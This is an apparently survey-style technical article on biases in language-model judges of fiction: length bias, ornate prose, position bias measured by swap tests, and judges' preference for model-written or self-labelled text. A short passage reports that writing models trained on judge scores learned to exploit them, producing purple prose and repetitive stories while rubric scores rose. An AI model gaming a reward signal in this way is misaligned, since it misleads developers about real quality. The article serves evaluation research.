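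Regression can't separate length from quality if one model always writes much longer stories than the others. The first formula also assumes that doubling a text's length has the same effect at any size. Readers may welcome a second 500 words but not a second 90,000, so a β estimated from short stories shouldn't be used to correct scores for novels.

### Ways to reduce length bias

EQ-Bench cuts stories to 4,000 characters, or about 700 words, so a model gains no advantage by writing beyond that limit, but a 700-word story can still benefit from being twice as long as its rival. Cutting can also make the comparison unfair. If one model writes a complete story in 650 words and another writes 2,000, the judge compares all of the first story with only about a third of the second. It might penalise the second story for stopping in the middle of a scene, or rate it too highly because a weak ending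 was cut off.

Cutting longer works to seven hundred words removes most of what the judge should assess. That length is about a quarter of the average creative text in LongJudgeBench and less than 1% of the average novel in Yang and Jin's collection. A judge that sees only the opening pages of a novel can assess the prose and perhaps the introduction of a character, but not whether the plot is coherent or the ending works.

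Giving every model the same target length avoids cutting texts, but models often miss the target. In *POLARIS*, Gemma 4 31B wrote only 36% of the words requested in the longest group of prompts. A benchmark can instead match texts by length after they are written. AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues' version of AlpacaEval, compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. They used it to test models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The trained models improved less on AdapAlpaca than on AlpacaEval, so part of their apparent improvement on AlpacaEval came from writing longer answers.

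Matching by length could also work for novels, since a benchmark can compare a 90,000-word novel with human novels of similar length. But it can't show whether the book is too long for its plot, because a 90,000-word novel that needed only 40,000 words would be compared only with other novels of about 90,000.

Balancing the data, as Fein and colleagues did, leaves the texts intact and removes the incentive to pick the longer one. It is probably the best choice for a training set with many pairs. But a set of a few hundred novels may have too few pairs in which the winning book is shorter by a given margin.

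A judge trained on balanced pairs may also favour longer stories less than readers do. In LitBench's original pairs, the longer story won 65.25% of the time, which is odds of 1.88 to 1. A developer who wants to predict readers' votes on unbalanced pairs can multiply the judge's odds for the longer story by 1.88 to restore readers' average preference for length. If the developer instead wants to reward quality and suspects that readers use length as a shortcut, leaving the judge uncorrected is better.

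Using several judges helps little if they share the bias. In PRIMEAPE, ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than annotators did. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that when one of the five best judges was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

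The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. This may not work well, because a judge can disregard the word count and still reward the extra detail in a longer text. It could also overcorrect and penalise stories that are long for good reasons. A developer can check for both problems by running the same pairs with and without the instruction. In the 300-pair example, suppose the instruction lowered the number of correct verdicts from 160 to 150 where readers preferred the longer story, but raised it from 44 to 60 where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy would rise from 68% to 70%, and balanced accuracy from 62% to 67.5%. If correct verdicts had risen only to 50 where readers preferred the shorter story, overall accuracy would have fallen to 66.7%, while balanced accuracy would have risen to 62.5%.

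### Ornate and incoherent prose

Ornate prose is a separate problem from length, because a short sentence can still be overwritten. The invented sentence "Grief was a glass bell that rang in the bones of the milk" has a literary rhythm and unusual images, but it is hard to say what it means. If a judge rewarded such sentences, balancing length would not correct the bias, and cutting every story to its first 700 words could even help writers who put their most striking images in the opening.

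Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason a judge might overrate such a sentence. Conditional entropy is high when words are hard to predict, whether or not they make sense, so a strange metaphor counts as a lot of information. In their experiments, GPT-4 did penalise illogical and inconsistent answers, but these were responses to practical requests, where a contradiction is plainly a fault. In fiction, a judge could mistake nonsense for a deliberate effect. This explanation is plausible, but experiments on chatbot answers can't confirm it.

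EQ-Bench is designed to control for this bias. Two of its nine criteria penalize showy vocabulary and poetic overload, and a third, for coherence, explicitly covers metaphor, so a story full of confused images should lose points on all three. In the pair that Surge AI published, however, the judge detected story A's poetic excess but still rated it the more coherent of the two, although Surge's expert had found it incoherent. One pair can't show how often this happens.

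EQ-Bench's figure for words of three or more syllables doesn't depend on the judge, so a developer could add it to the regression alongside length to test whether the judge favours showy vocabulary. This would detect only one kind of ornate style. It would miss the sentence about grief, which has no words longer than two syllables, and it can't show whether an image makes sense.

A developer also can't rely on the judge's explanation. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read judges' explanations without seeing the answers and say which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers inferred the same wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. The explanations were for chatbot answers, but a judge of fiction could also defend a meaningless metaphor convincingly.

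A preference for ornate prose does more damage when the judge's scores are used to train a writing model, because the model can learn to exploit it. Rajendhran and colleagues' model turned to purple prose when they rewarded it for literary strengths. Motwani and colleagues found a related problem when they used a fixed rubric to train a small model to write stories. The rubric score rose nearly to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version didn't improve consistently. Its stories repeated more phrases, and some contained stray words from other languages.

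They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The score on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 training steps and then declined. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and had the judge compare stories in pairs instead of scoring each one. On FictionBench, a set of story prompts with GPT-5.2 as judge, the resulting model beat the untrained one in 73.9% of comparisons, while the model trained on the fixed rubric did so in 57.5%. The method makes it harder to exploit a single criterion, but if the judge favors empty metaphors under every criterion, training will still reward them when the criteria change.

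Readers' votes may provide a better correction. Fein and colleagues found confusing plots and strange diction among the stories that lost in LitBench, and a judge trained on those votes could learn to penalise both. But people wrote all the stories in LitBench, so it probably has few examples of the fluent, image-heavy prose that language models produce.

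## Bias from the order in which stories are shown

A judge has position bias if it favours the text in a particular position, whatever its content. Some judges favour the first of two stories and others the second. Any effect of order on a verdict is an error, because order has no bearing on a story's quality. Length is different, since readers may have good reasons to prefer a longer story.

The swap test measures this error without human readers. The judge compares stories X and Y with X first, then again with Y first. If it picks X and then Y, it has chosen the story shown first both times and contradicted itself. Swap inconsistency is the share of pairs in which this happens.

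Some of these contradictions between the two orders come from indecision. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders for half of all pairs, so only a rate well above 50% proves by itself that position affects the verdicts. At lower rates, it helps to count how often each position wins, because random choices would favour both equally. Repeating a comparison in the same order also shows how much the verdict varies by chance.

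Measured position bias also depends on how software reads the judge's verdict. Some evaluation software checks whether "A" or "B" is more probable as the judge's first token, instead of using its written answer. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice at that point returned whichever answer was shown first. This shifted measured position bias by 42 percentage points but changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions.

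### Swap results on creative writing

Chen and colleagues ran the swap test on LongJudgeBench's 263 creative-writing pairs, not all of which are fiction. They gave the judges no rubric and set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness. The last two columns are calculated from their published results:

| Judge | Swap inconsistency | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Right in both orders, all pairs |
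|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 57% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 64% | 54% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 61% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 68% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 65% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 72% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 55% | 12% |

The range is about as wide on general questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B on 1,120 pairs of answers.

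LongJudgeBench's accuracy figures average both orders. An inconsistent pair always adds one right verdict and one wrong one, so it counts as 50% accurate. If q is the share of inconsistent pairs and a is the accuracy on the rest, then

accuracy = (1 − q)a + 0.5q

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a reported accuracy of 58.4% and a *q* of 0.62, so *a* is (0.584 − 0.31)/0.38, or 72%. Kimi-K2.6 has an accuracy of 55.9% and a *q* of 0.106, so *a* is about 57%.

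The formula assumes that the judge always names a winner and that no run fails. Chen and colleagues count failed runs as wrong, and a tie would also count as wrong because these pairs all have a human favourite. Either would make the calculated *a* too low. The published percentages convert to whole numbers of pairs for all eight judges, as expected if ties and failures were rare. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 72 of its 100 consistent pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 133 of 235.

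Kimi-K2.6 is therefore the most consistent judge in the table, but its consistent verdicts are only slightly better than guesses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict changes on most pairs when the order of the stories is swapped, but its verdicts on the other 100 pairs are still informative. This doesn't show that it is the better judge, because those 100 pairs are probably the easier ones and Kimi-K2.6 might do just as well on them. The 72% score on those pairs also has a margin of error of about nine points.

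Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, found a similar contrast with short stories. When they swapped the order of the stories in 30 pairs, their judge kept its preference on creative quality in 83.3% of them, but it agreed with a human rater on only 40.0%. On whether the stories followed their instructions, the judge was less consistent (76.7%) but agreed with the rater more often (63.3%). The sample is small, and only one person rated each pair. Raters could also call a tie, so guessing would score below 50%, but the kappa for creative quality was just 0.08, close to chance. The judge was no more consistent on quality when it recorded its assessment of each component before choosing, and kept 80.0% of its preferences after the swap.

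### Close pairs and distant pairs

Position bias matters most when two texts are nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry formula can show this with an extra term γ for the advantage of being first:

P(first text wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_first − r_second + γ)))

Suppose γ is 1. A story that is better by 0.2 wins 77% of the time when it comes first but only 31% when it comes second, so the order usually decides the result. A story that is better by 3 wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, so the same bias rarely reverses the verdict.

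Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that swap inconsistency is a poor way to choose a judge because the effect of a wrong verdict depends on the pair. When two texts are close in strength, the ranking model predicts mixed results, and a wrong verdict has little effect on the ranking. A wrong verdict on texts that are far apart distorts it much more. In their simulation, all the judges agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but made their mistakes on different pairs. Judges whose mistakes fell on texts far apart in strength produced worse rankings.

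They then tested six models on school reading passages, which teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and on student essays. On the reading passages, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped. The rate was 9% for the closest quarter of pairs and 46% for the most distant quarter. Its final ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict in 78% of pairs, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the teachers'. Across both sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs and 0.56 with overall consistency, though the latter was not statistically significant.

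This is reassuring for a benchmark that includes very good and very bad writers, but less so at the top of a leaderboard, where most pairs are close in quality, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge. A judge that supplies a training reward often has to choose between two stories by the same model, which are also likely to be close.

### Running both orders

The usual remedy is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This stops a text from gaining an advantage by coming first. It doesn't make the model better at telling which text is better, because when the verdict changes with the order, each text gets half a win.

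A benchmark that shows each pair in only one order can misstate a judge's accuracy. If all of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's inconsistent verdicts went to the first text, and the text that readers preferred came first in 60% of pairs, its accuracy would be 0.38 × 0.72 + 0.62 × 0.60, or 65%, instead of 58%. Human data can be lopsided in this way. In PRIMEAPE, annotators who chose a winner preferred response A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety. Response A may have been the better answer more often, or the annotators may have had a position bias. In either case, a judge that always chose A would seem more accurate than it is. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges tended to favour the first position, though the effect varied between criteria and languages.

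Comparing two novels in both orders means the judge has to read each book twice. For two average novels from Yang and Jin's collection, that takes 484,000 tokens. If each novel is compared with ten others, the judge has to read it 20 times.

### Counting inconsistent pairs as ties

*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of language models as judges, credits Zheng and colleagues with a stricter rule that counts a pair as a tie if the two verdicts conflict. This rule takes as much computation as averaging, since the judge still reads each pair twice, and it produces the same ranking if a tie counts as half a win for each text.

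How a study handles ties affects the accuracy it reports and the training data it selects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is more accurate than Kimi-K2.6 when both orders are averaged (58.4% to 55.9%) and when ties are left out (72% to 57%), but less accurate when ties count as wrong (27% to 51%). A developer who kept only the consistent pairs for training would get 100 labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 235 from Kimi-K2.6, but a larger share of Kimi-K2.6's labels would be wrong. Discarding ties also removes many of the close comparisons that a writing model needs to learn fine distinctions.

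### Correcting a measured side bias

Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark, which rates models by pairwise margins, corrects for its judges' bias towards one position. To see how such a correction can work, suppose a judge prefers story X by 3 points when X comes first, and story Y by 1 point when Y comes first. Coming first is then worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points, and X's real lead is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point, which the tie rule would discard.

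Once the developer has used other pairs to measure the judge's average side bias as 2 points, the judge needs to read a new pair only once, because subtracting 2 from X's lead of 3 also gives a lead of 1. For novels, this costs nearly half as much as running both orders. The developer still needs to run some pairs in both orders to measure the bias, and should randomise the order of the rest so that no writer usually comes first. For judges that give only wins and losses, a program can estimate the effect of order, γ, along with the texts' strengths. *DIAL* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry model that does this and estimates γ separately from the judges' fit with human preferences.

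A correction based on one type of text may fail on another. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases on Brocai and Becker's reading passages but in only 3% on the student essays. Applying the correction from the passages to the essays would have made the bias worse. GPT-4o-mini's bias also changes direction. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions, while in *BayesJudge* (2026), a study of news summaries, it favoured the second text in 273 of the 300 pairs where it clearly followed position.

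Subtracting a judge's average bias also misses biases that cancel out across pairs. *BayesJudge* estimates almost no side bias for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, although the model chose the first position in both orders for 38 pairs and the second position in both orders for 68. Subtracting that estimate would leave nearly all of these contradictory verdicts in place.

Correcting for position can bring only a small benefit. *LCES* (2025), which scores student essays through pairwise comparisons, measured agreement with human scores using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. On one set of essays, the correction raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536 for Mistral-7B, which had changed its verdict on 51.4% of pairs when the order changed. For GPT-4o-mini, agreement fell from 0.664 to 0.658.

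Developers who train their own judge can try to prevent the bias instead. *JudgeLM* (2023) adds a swapped copy of each training pair, with the scores swapped to match, so that position no longer predicts the scores. The paper criticises judging each pair in both orders because it takes twice as long and leaves the judge unchanged. But training a judge this way on novels would require many labelled pairs of whole books.

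### Scoring each story by itself

Pointwise scoring avoids this bias because the judge sees only one story at a time. *Split and Merge* (2023) excludes the format from its study of position bias for that reason, and *WebNovelBench* uses it partly to avoid the bias. It also takes by far the least compute for novels, because the judge reads each book once instead of ten or twenty times.

The drawback is that the coarse scale described earlier can leave many books with the same score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges' scores also depend on the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores and the criteria. The remedy is to rotate the lists and average the results, but each rotation means judging the book again, and five rotations would take about 605,000 tokens per novel.

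Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal order bias. *WebNovelBench* scored a selection of classic Chinese novels eleven times and found very little variation, but a judge that always gave too much weight to the first criterion would also give consistent scores.

### Chapters and whole books

There appears to be no published swap test on whole chapters or books. Lech Mazur has a separate position-bias benchmark of story pairs. *Ingest*, a summary of its files, lists 193 pairs and 386 prompts, one for each order of each pair. Mazur (2026) reported that Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, at 20%, but the model's coverage was only 55%, so a judge may look consistent partly because it leaves many pairs unresolved. Yang and Jin used whole novels, but their judge evaluated each book separately, so there was no order to swap.

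The longest texts with a published swap test seem to be the medical reviews in LongJudgeBench, which average 4,764 tokens, or about 3,600 words. The eight judges in the table had an average inconsistency of 38% on the reviews and 37% on creative writing. Five judges were less consistent on the reviews than on creative writing, and three were more consistent. Kimi-K2.6's inconsistency was 10.6% on creative writing and 23.3% on the reviews, while GPT-4o-mini's was 78.7% on creative writing and 48.9% on the reviews. The two sets differ in subject as well as length, and both are far shorter than a novel.

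Position bias could be larger or smaller with books. When a judge finishes reading two average novels, the end of the first is 121,000 tokens back, so the second may influence the verdict more. But two novels may differ so clearly in quality that their order hardly matters. A developer could test this without paying any readers by having the judge compare 50 pairs of average novels in both orders. The test would take about 24 million tokens, though an inconsistency rate of 40% would have a margin of error of 14 points.

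Even that test would miss a bias from where a passage falls within each book. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) altered passages in documents and found that judges' similarity scores depended on where the alteration was, even in documents of five sentences or fewer. A plot hole in chapter 2 might therefore lower a novel's score more, or less, than the same plot hole in chapter 30. Swapping the two novels leaves the plot hole in the same chapter, so a developer would have to move it within the book to measure the effect.

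## Bias towards text by models and by famous authors

A judge may score a story differently because of who wrote it, even without seeing the author's name. A judge has self-preference if it favours text from its own model or model family more than other judges or readers do. It has model-text preference if it favours text by any language model over human text that readers rate as equal. A judge may also give a passage a higher score because it recognises the passage as coming from a famous author or book.

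A judge's bias towards its own prose and a bias towards model prose in general can produce the same result. When GPT-5.5 rates a story by GPT-5.5 above one by a person, either bias may be the cause, or the story may be better.

### How to tell the biases apart

Suppose that models A and B write stories, then judge both sets against human stories on the same prompts:

| Judge | Picks A's story over the human one | Picks B's story over the human one |
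|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 65% |

Judge A picks model A's stories 80% of the time and model B's 70% of the time. Judge B also favors A's stories by 10 points, picking them 75% of the time and B's 65% of the time. The judges show no sign of self-preference, because on average they pick their own model's stories (80% and 65%) and the other model's stories (70% and 75%) equally often, 72.5% of the time.

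The judges pick the model stories 72.5% of the time, which shows a bias towards model text only if readers pick them less often. The judges' preference is 22.5 percentage points too strong if readers pick the model stories half the time, but the judges aren't biased on average if readers also pick them 72.5% of the time. Adding more judges can't show whether they are biased, because they may all share the same bias.

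To detect deference to famous authors, a researcher can have the judge score the same passage with and without the author's name. If the judge might recognise the passage anyway, the researcher needs to compare its scores for famous and obscure passages that readers who don't know the sources rate equally. The judge's own scores can't be used to measure quality, because any bias in them would be mistaken for quality.

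### Human and model stories under one judge

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* compared readers with a judge on 200 very short stories. The researchers drew 100 at random from a collection of r/WritingPrompts stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 stories of 200 to 500 words from other prompts in the same collection. The 115 readers, who ranged from university researchers to people outside academia, gave 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story. They scored each story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written it.

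The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, which also had no information about the authors. It scored each quality in a fresh conversation, so a score it had already given for fluency, for example, couldn't influence its score for originality. The researchers ran it three times. The average scores were:

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: model stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: model stories |
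|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
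| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers gave the model stories slightly higher scores on everything except surprise, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The judge gave the model stories significantly higher scores on all eleven qualities. On six of them, it gave every model story a perfect 5, so it could not have ranked the five models on those qualities.

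Averaged over the eleven qualities, the judge scored the model stories 0.40 points higher than the human stories, and readers scored them 0.14 points higher. Model-text preference is the difference between these two leads. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the judge favored the model stories clearly more than readers did on novelty, flexibility, fluency and authenticity. On overall creativity, the leads were almost equal, at 0.10 with the judge and 0.11 with readers, but the judge gave the human stories 4.90, which left the model stories almost no room to score higher.

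Every model story got the maximum score of 5 for fluency, so a developer who used these scores to choose between a model's story and a human's would always get the model's story or a tie. The prompt may be partly responsible for the high scores. It defined a 5 as clear and strong evidence of the quality, which a merely competent story might provide. It also asked for the score before the justification, so the judge's stated reasons couldn't affect the score.

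The readers' ratings are uncertain too. The margin of error around their 0.11-point difference in creativity is about 0.25, so they may really have preferred the model stories by a third of a point. Also, 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so people who chose Italian read a language model's wording. This may have hidden differences in prose that the judge could detect.

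Length bias is an unlikely explanation because the human stories were probably longer than the models'. Stories in the WritingPrompts collection average 735 words (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*).

The researchers call the judge's behaviour self-preference, but the judge, Llama-3.3, wrote none of the stories. Their result is evidence of a preference for text written by models, and it comes from a single judge that is weaker than the best current models.

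### Whether judges favour their own models

Evidence from shorter, more practical texts separates the two biases. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five models describe products, research papers and films, then had the same models choose between these descriptions and human ones. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human versions 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

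Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed these results to look for self-preference. The method extends the example with models A and B to five writers and five judges:

share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + judge effect + γ

The writer effect measures how much a writer's text appeals to all the judges, and the judge effect measures how much a judge likes model text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when a model judges its own text. When every writer is paired with every judge, γ equals the average share for a model's own text minus the average share for other models' text.

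Across all the texts, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin also reassigned the judges in all 120 possible ways, so that "own" text usually came from a different model. γ was at least as large in 17 of these arrangements, so chance could easily have produced it. The model that wrote a set of descriptions was the judge that chose them most often for only four of the 15 sets.

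This rules out a large self-preference in these five models, which date from 2024 or earlier, but they could still have a small one. For film summaries, the texts closest to fiction, γ was 5.4 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 12.1. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses that the question bears on its business. The calculations use public data, so others can check them.

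Position bias can distort this measurement. Llama 3.1 70B seemed biased against its own product descriptions, choosing them almost 20 points less often than the other judges did. But the order of the texts decided 72% of Llama's verdicts on these descriptions, compared with an average of 26% for the other judges. When Żatuchin counted only the comparisons in which the judge gave the same answer in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the other judges did.

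Stahl and colleagues tested whether models prefer feedback written by models from their own family. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compared pieces of feedback on stories, some of it written by smaller models from the same families. Gemma's win rate was 3.80 points higher with the Gemma judge than with the other two judges, and Llama's was 2.63 points higher with the Llama judge, but Qwen's was 2.78 points lower with the Qwen judge. The average difference is only 1.2 points. These judges read advice about stories instead of fiction, and the comparison can't detect a bias that all three share.

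Other researchers have found larger family effects. Żatuchin cites Awuni and colleagues, who measured advantages of 3.4 to 8.4 points in four families of open models, and Philipp and colleagues, who found advantages of 6.6 and 11.5 points on medical questions.

### How quality can look like self-preference

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed prose style from the comparison. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and had each model choose the 20 most useful for a single story, 30 times over. The same models then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had chosen each one.

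Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high scores, which suggests that the sets were good. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a model that accounted for how generous each judge was and how well each model's sets scored overall. They also left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. After these adjustments, judges scored their own sets 0.003 points higher.

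With all ten judges included, the advantage was 0.18 points. A further analysis, which allowed self-preference to differ between judges, found no significant average effect but large differences between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the criterion. One judge may therefore score its own work half a point higher, while another scores its own half a point lower.

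*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found biases in both directions. The researchers collected answers from 20 models to 100 general requests and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score them on a ten-point scale. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer over an equally good one, counting only choices that stayed the same when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. They then subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own.

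LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against itself. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the alternatives and three were close to neutral.

These figures probably overstate how much self-preference differs between judges. The two models that scored the answers agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.66), so some pairs may not have been equal. The baseline also can't identify a style that judges in general like. If LongCat's answers appealed to other judges just as strongly, its choices would reflect a shared taste, as Żatuchin found with GPT-4's product descriptions. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues would need to compare LongCat's choices with other judges'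 on the same pairs.

An average close to zero therefore does little to help a developer who has to choose one judge. The developer needs to compare that judge's scores for its own model's stories with the scores that other judges, and preferably readers, give the same stories.

### Whether judges favour predictable prose

If judges share a preference for model-written text, it may be because they can predict it easily. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a text's surprise score is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in the text. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to this average.

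In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity*, the judge gave less predictable stories (those with higher perplexity) lower scores on all eleven qualities. The correlation was moderate for novelty and originality, although less predictable stories might be expected to score higher on both. Part of this pattern may come from the difference between the two groups of stories, since the judge favoured those written by models. Among the model stories alone, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction. Readers also gave slightly lower scores to less predictable stories, with a correlation of −0.23 for effectiveness, so a judge that does the same isn't necessarily biased.

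Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked whether a model develops this taste during post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. They used two families of open models with seven billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Each version wrote stories of up to 220 tokens and then judged 200 pairs of the other family's stories.

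Training did make the writing more predictable. To a model from the other family, the trained versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising than the raw model's for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. To find out whether the judges' taste had changed in the same way, the researchers fitted this formula:

chance of picking X = a + b × (X's surprise − Y's surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

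A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories. When asked which story was better, the raw OLMo-2 model had a b of −0.057 and the final version had −0.069. The average pair differed by 0.40 in surprise, so predictability raised the more predictable story's chance of winning by 2.3 percentage points before training and 2.8 after. Zephyr's judges slightly preferred the less predictable story. The data don't rule out that training increased the preference for predictable stories by about five points on the pairs that differed most in surprise.

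Models wrote all the stories in this experiment, so it can't show why a judge would prefer a model's story to a person's. The pairs also combined stories from different stages of training, which makes predictability hard to separate from other effects of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to isolate predictability by having one model write less predictable stories, but the stories were often incoherent. In one, a character's map showed a river that hadn't existed for centuries. When the two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them.

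The same study also found that some judges were unreliable when asked about creativity. In a basic test, each judge compared a story with the same words in random order. Asked which text was "better", every judge chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was "more creative", the raw models still passed, but none of the trained versions chose the real story more than 48% of the time. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled words in 87% of pairs. Larger judges may not have this problem, but the test is inexpensive and needs no human readers.

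### Author labels and famous works

Labels can bias a judge that shows no self-preference when authorship is hidden. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed their ten judges sets of story elements labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model", and some of the labels were false. On a seven-point scale, the judges' own sets averaged 4.92 when labelled as their own and 4.50 when labelled as another model's. Sets by other models averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same two labels. The label therefore changed the average score by more than 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to the sets labelled as their own.

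This design doesn't need an outside measure of quality, because the same set receives both labels. It doesn't test famous names, but Chae and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to doing so. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) found that judges most favoured work labelled as an expert's, then a person's, then a language model's, then an unknown author's. Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave blog posts higher scores when they were labelled as Claude's and lower scores when they were labelled as Gemini's. A judge that responds to such labels could plausibly respond to a novelist's name on a title page.

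Judges don't always favour model-written fiction. In SAGE (2026), judges gave canonical fiction an average score of 4.02, pulp fiction 3.85 and model-written fiction 2.83. This is compatible with the results on Reddit stories, because the human writing is different. Readers thought the Reddit stories were about as good as the models', whereas the experts in *Art or Artifice?* strongly preferred professional stories to those of 2023 models. A judge can also rank the classics first and still overrate model prose. For example, if readers put canonical fiction 2 points above model fiction, the 1.19-point gap in SAGE would be too small.

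A language model may also favour classics because they are famous. Well-known passages probably appear many times in its training data, along with critics' praise for them, so it may recognise a passage without the author's name. A passage it has memorised is easy for it to predict, so a preference for predictable text would have the same effect as a bias towards famous work.

The pulp stories provide a partial check. They have much less critical prestige than the classics, but they scored only 0.17 points lower, and 1.02 points above the model-written fiction. Unless the pulp stories are at least as good as the classics, literary reputation probably added no more than about 0.17 points to the classics' score, and it can't explain pulp's lead over model fiction. But the three averages can't rule out that the judges recognised some of the pulp stories too, or favoured published prose in general.

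A more direct test would have the judge name the author and title after scoring each passage, then compare the scores of recognised and unrecognised passages that readers rate equally. The readers' ratings are essential because the best-known passages may also be the best written. Some memorised passages would still be counted as unrecognised, because a judge can be familiar with a text without being able to name it.

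Older language models showed little sign of favouring published work when they judged fiction. If the 2023 models in *Art or Artifice?* had strongly favoured it, their verdicts would have matched the experts' much more often. Newer models may recognise far more text.

### What the remedies can correct

Using a judge from a different model family removes direct self-preference, and is a sensible precaution for a leaderboard like EQ-Bench, where a Claude model judges other Claude models. But it doesn't remove a preference for model-written text. Llama-3.3 gave nearly perfect scores to stories by models from five other developers. A panel of judges from several families has the same limitation if all its judges share that preference.

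A preference for model-written text can also affect a ranking that contains only models. Laurito's data suggest that it raises some models' scores more than others, which could change their order. People chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29%, a difference of 7 points. The five model judges chose GPT-4's 77% to 95% of the time and GPT-3.5's 55% to 76%, a difference of roughly 20 points.

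Hiding the author takes almost no effort and prevents the label effects that Chae and colleagues measured. For a novel, this means removing the title page, dedication, author's note and any file name that identifies the writer. But a famous novel would still be recognisable from its characters and places. Changing the names throughout the book might help, although the plot could still identify it.

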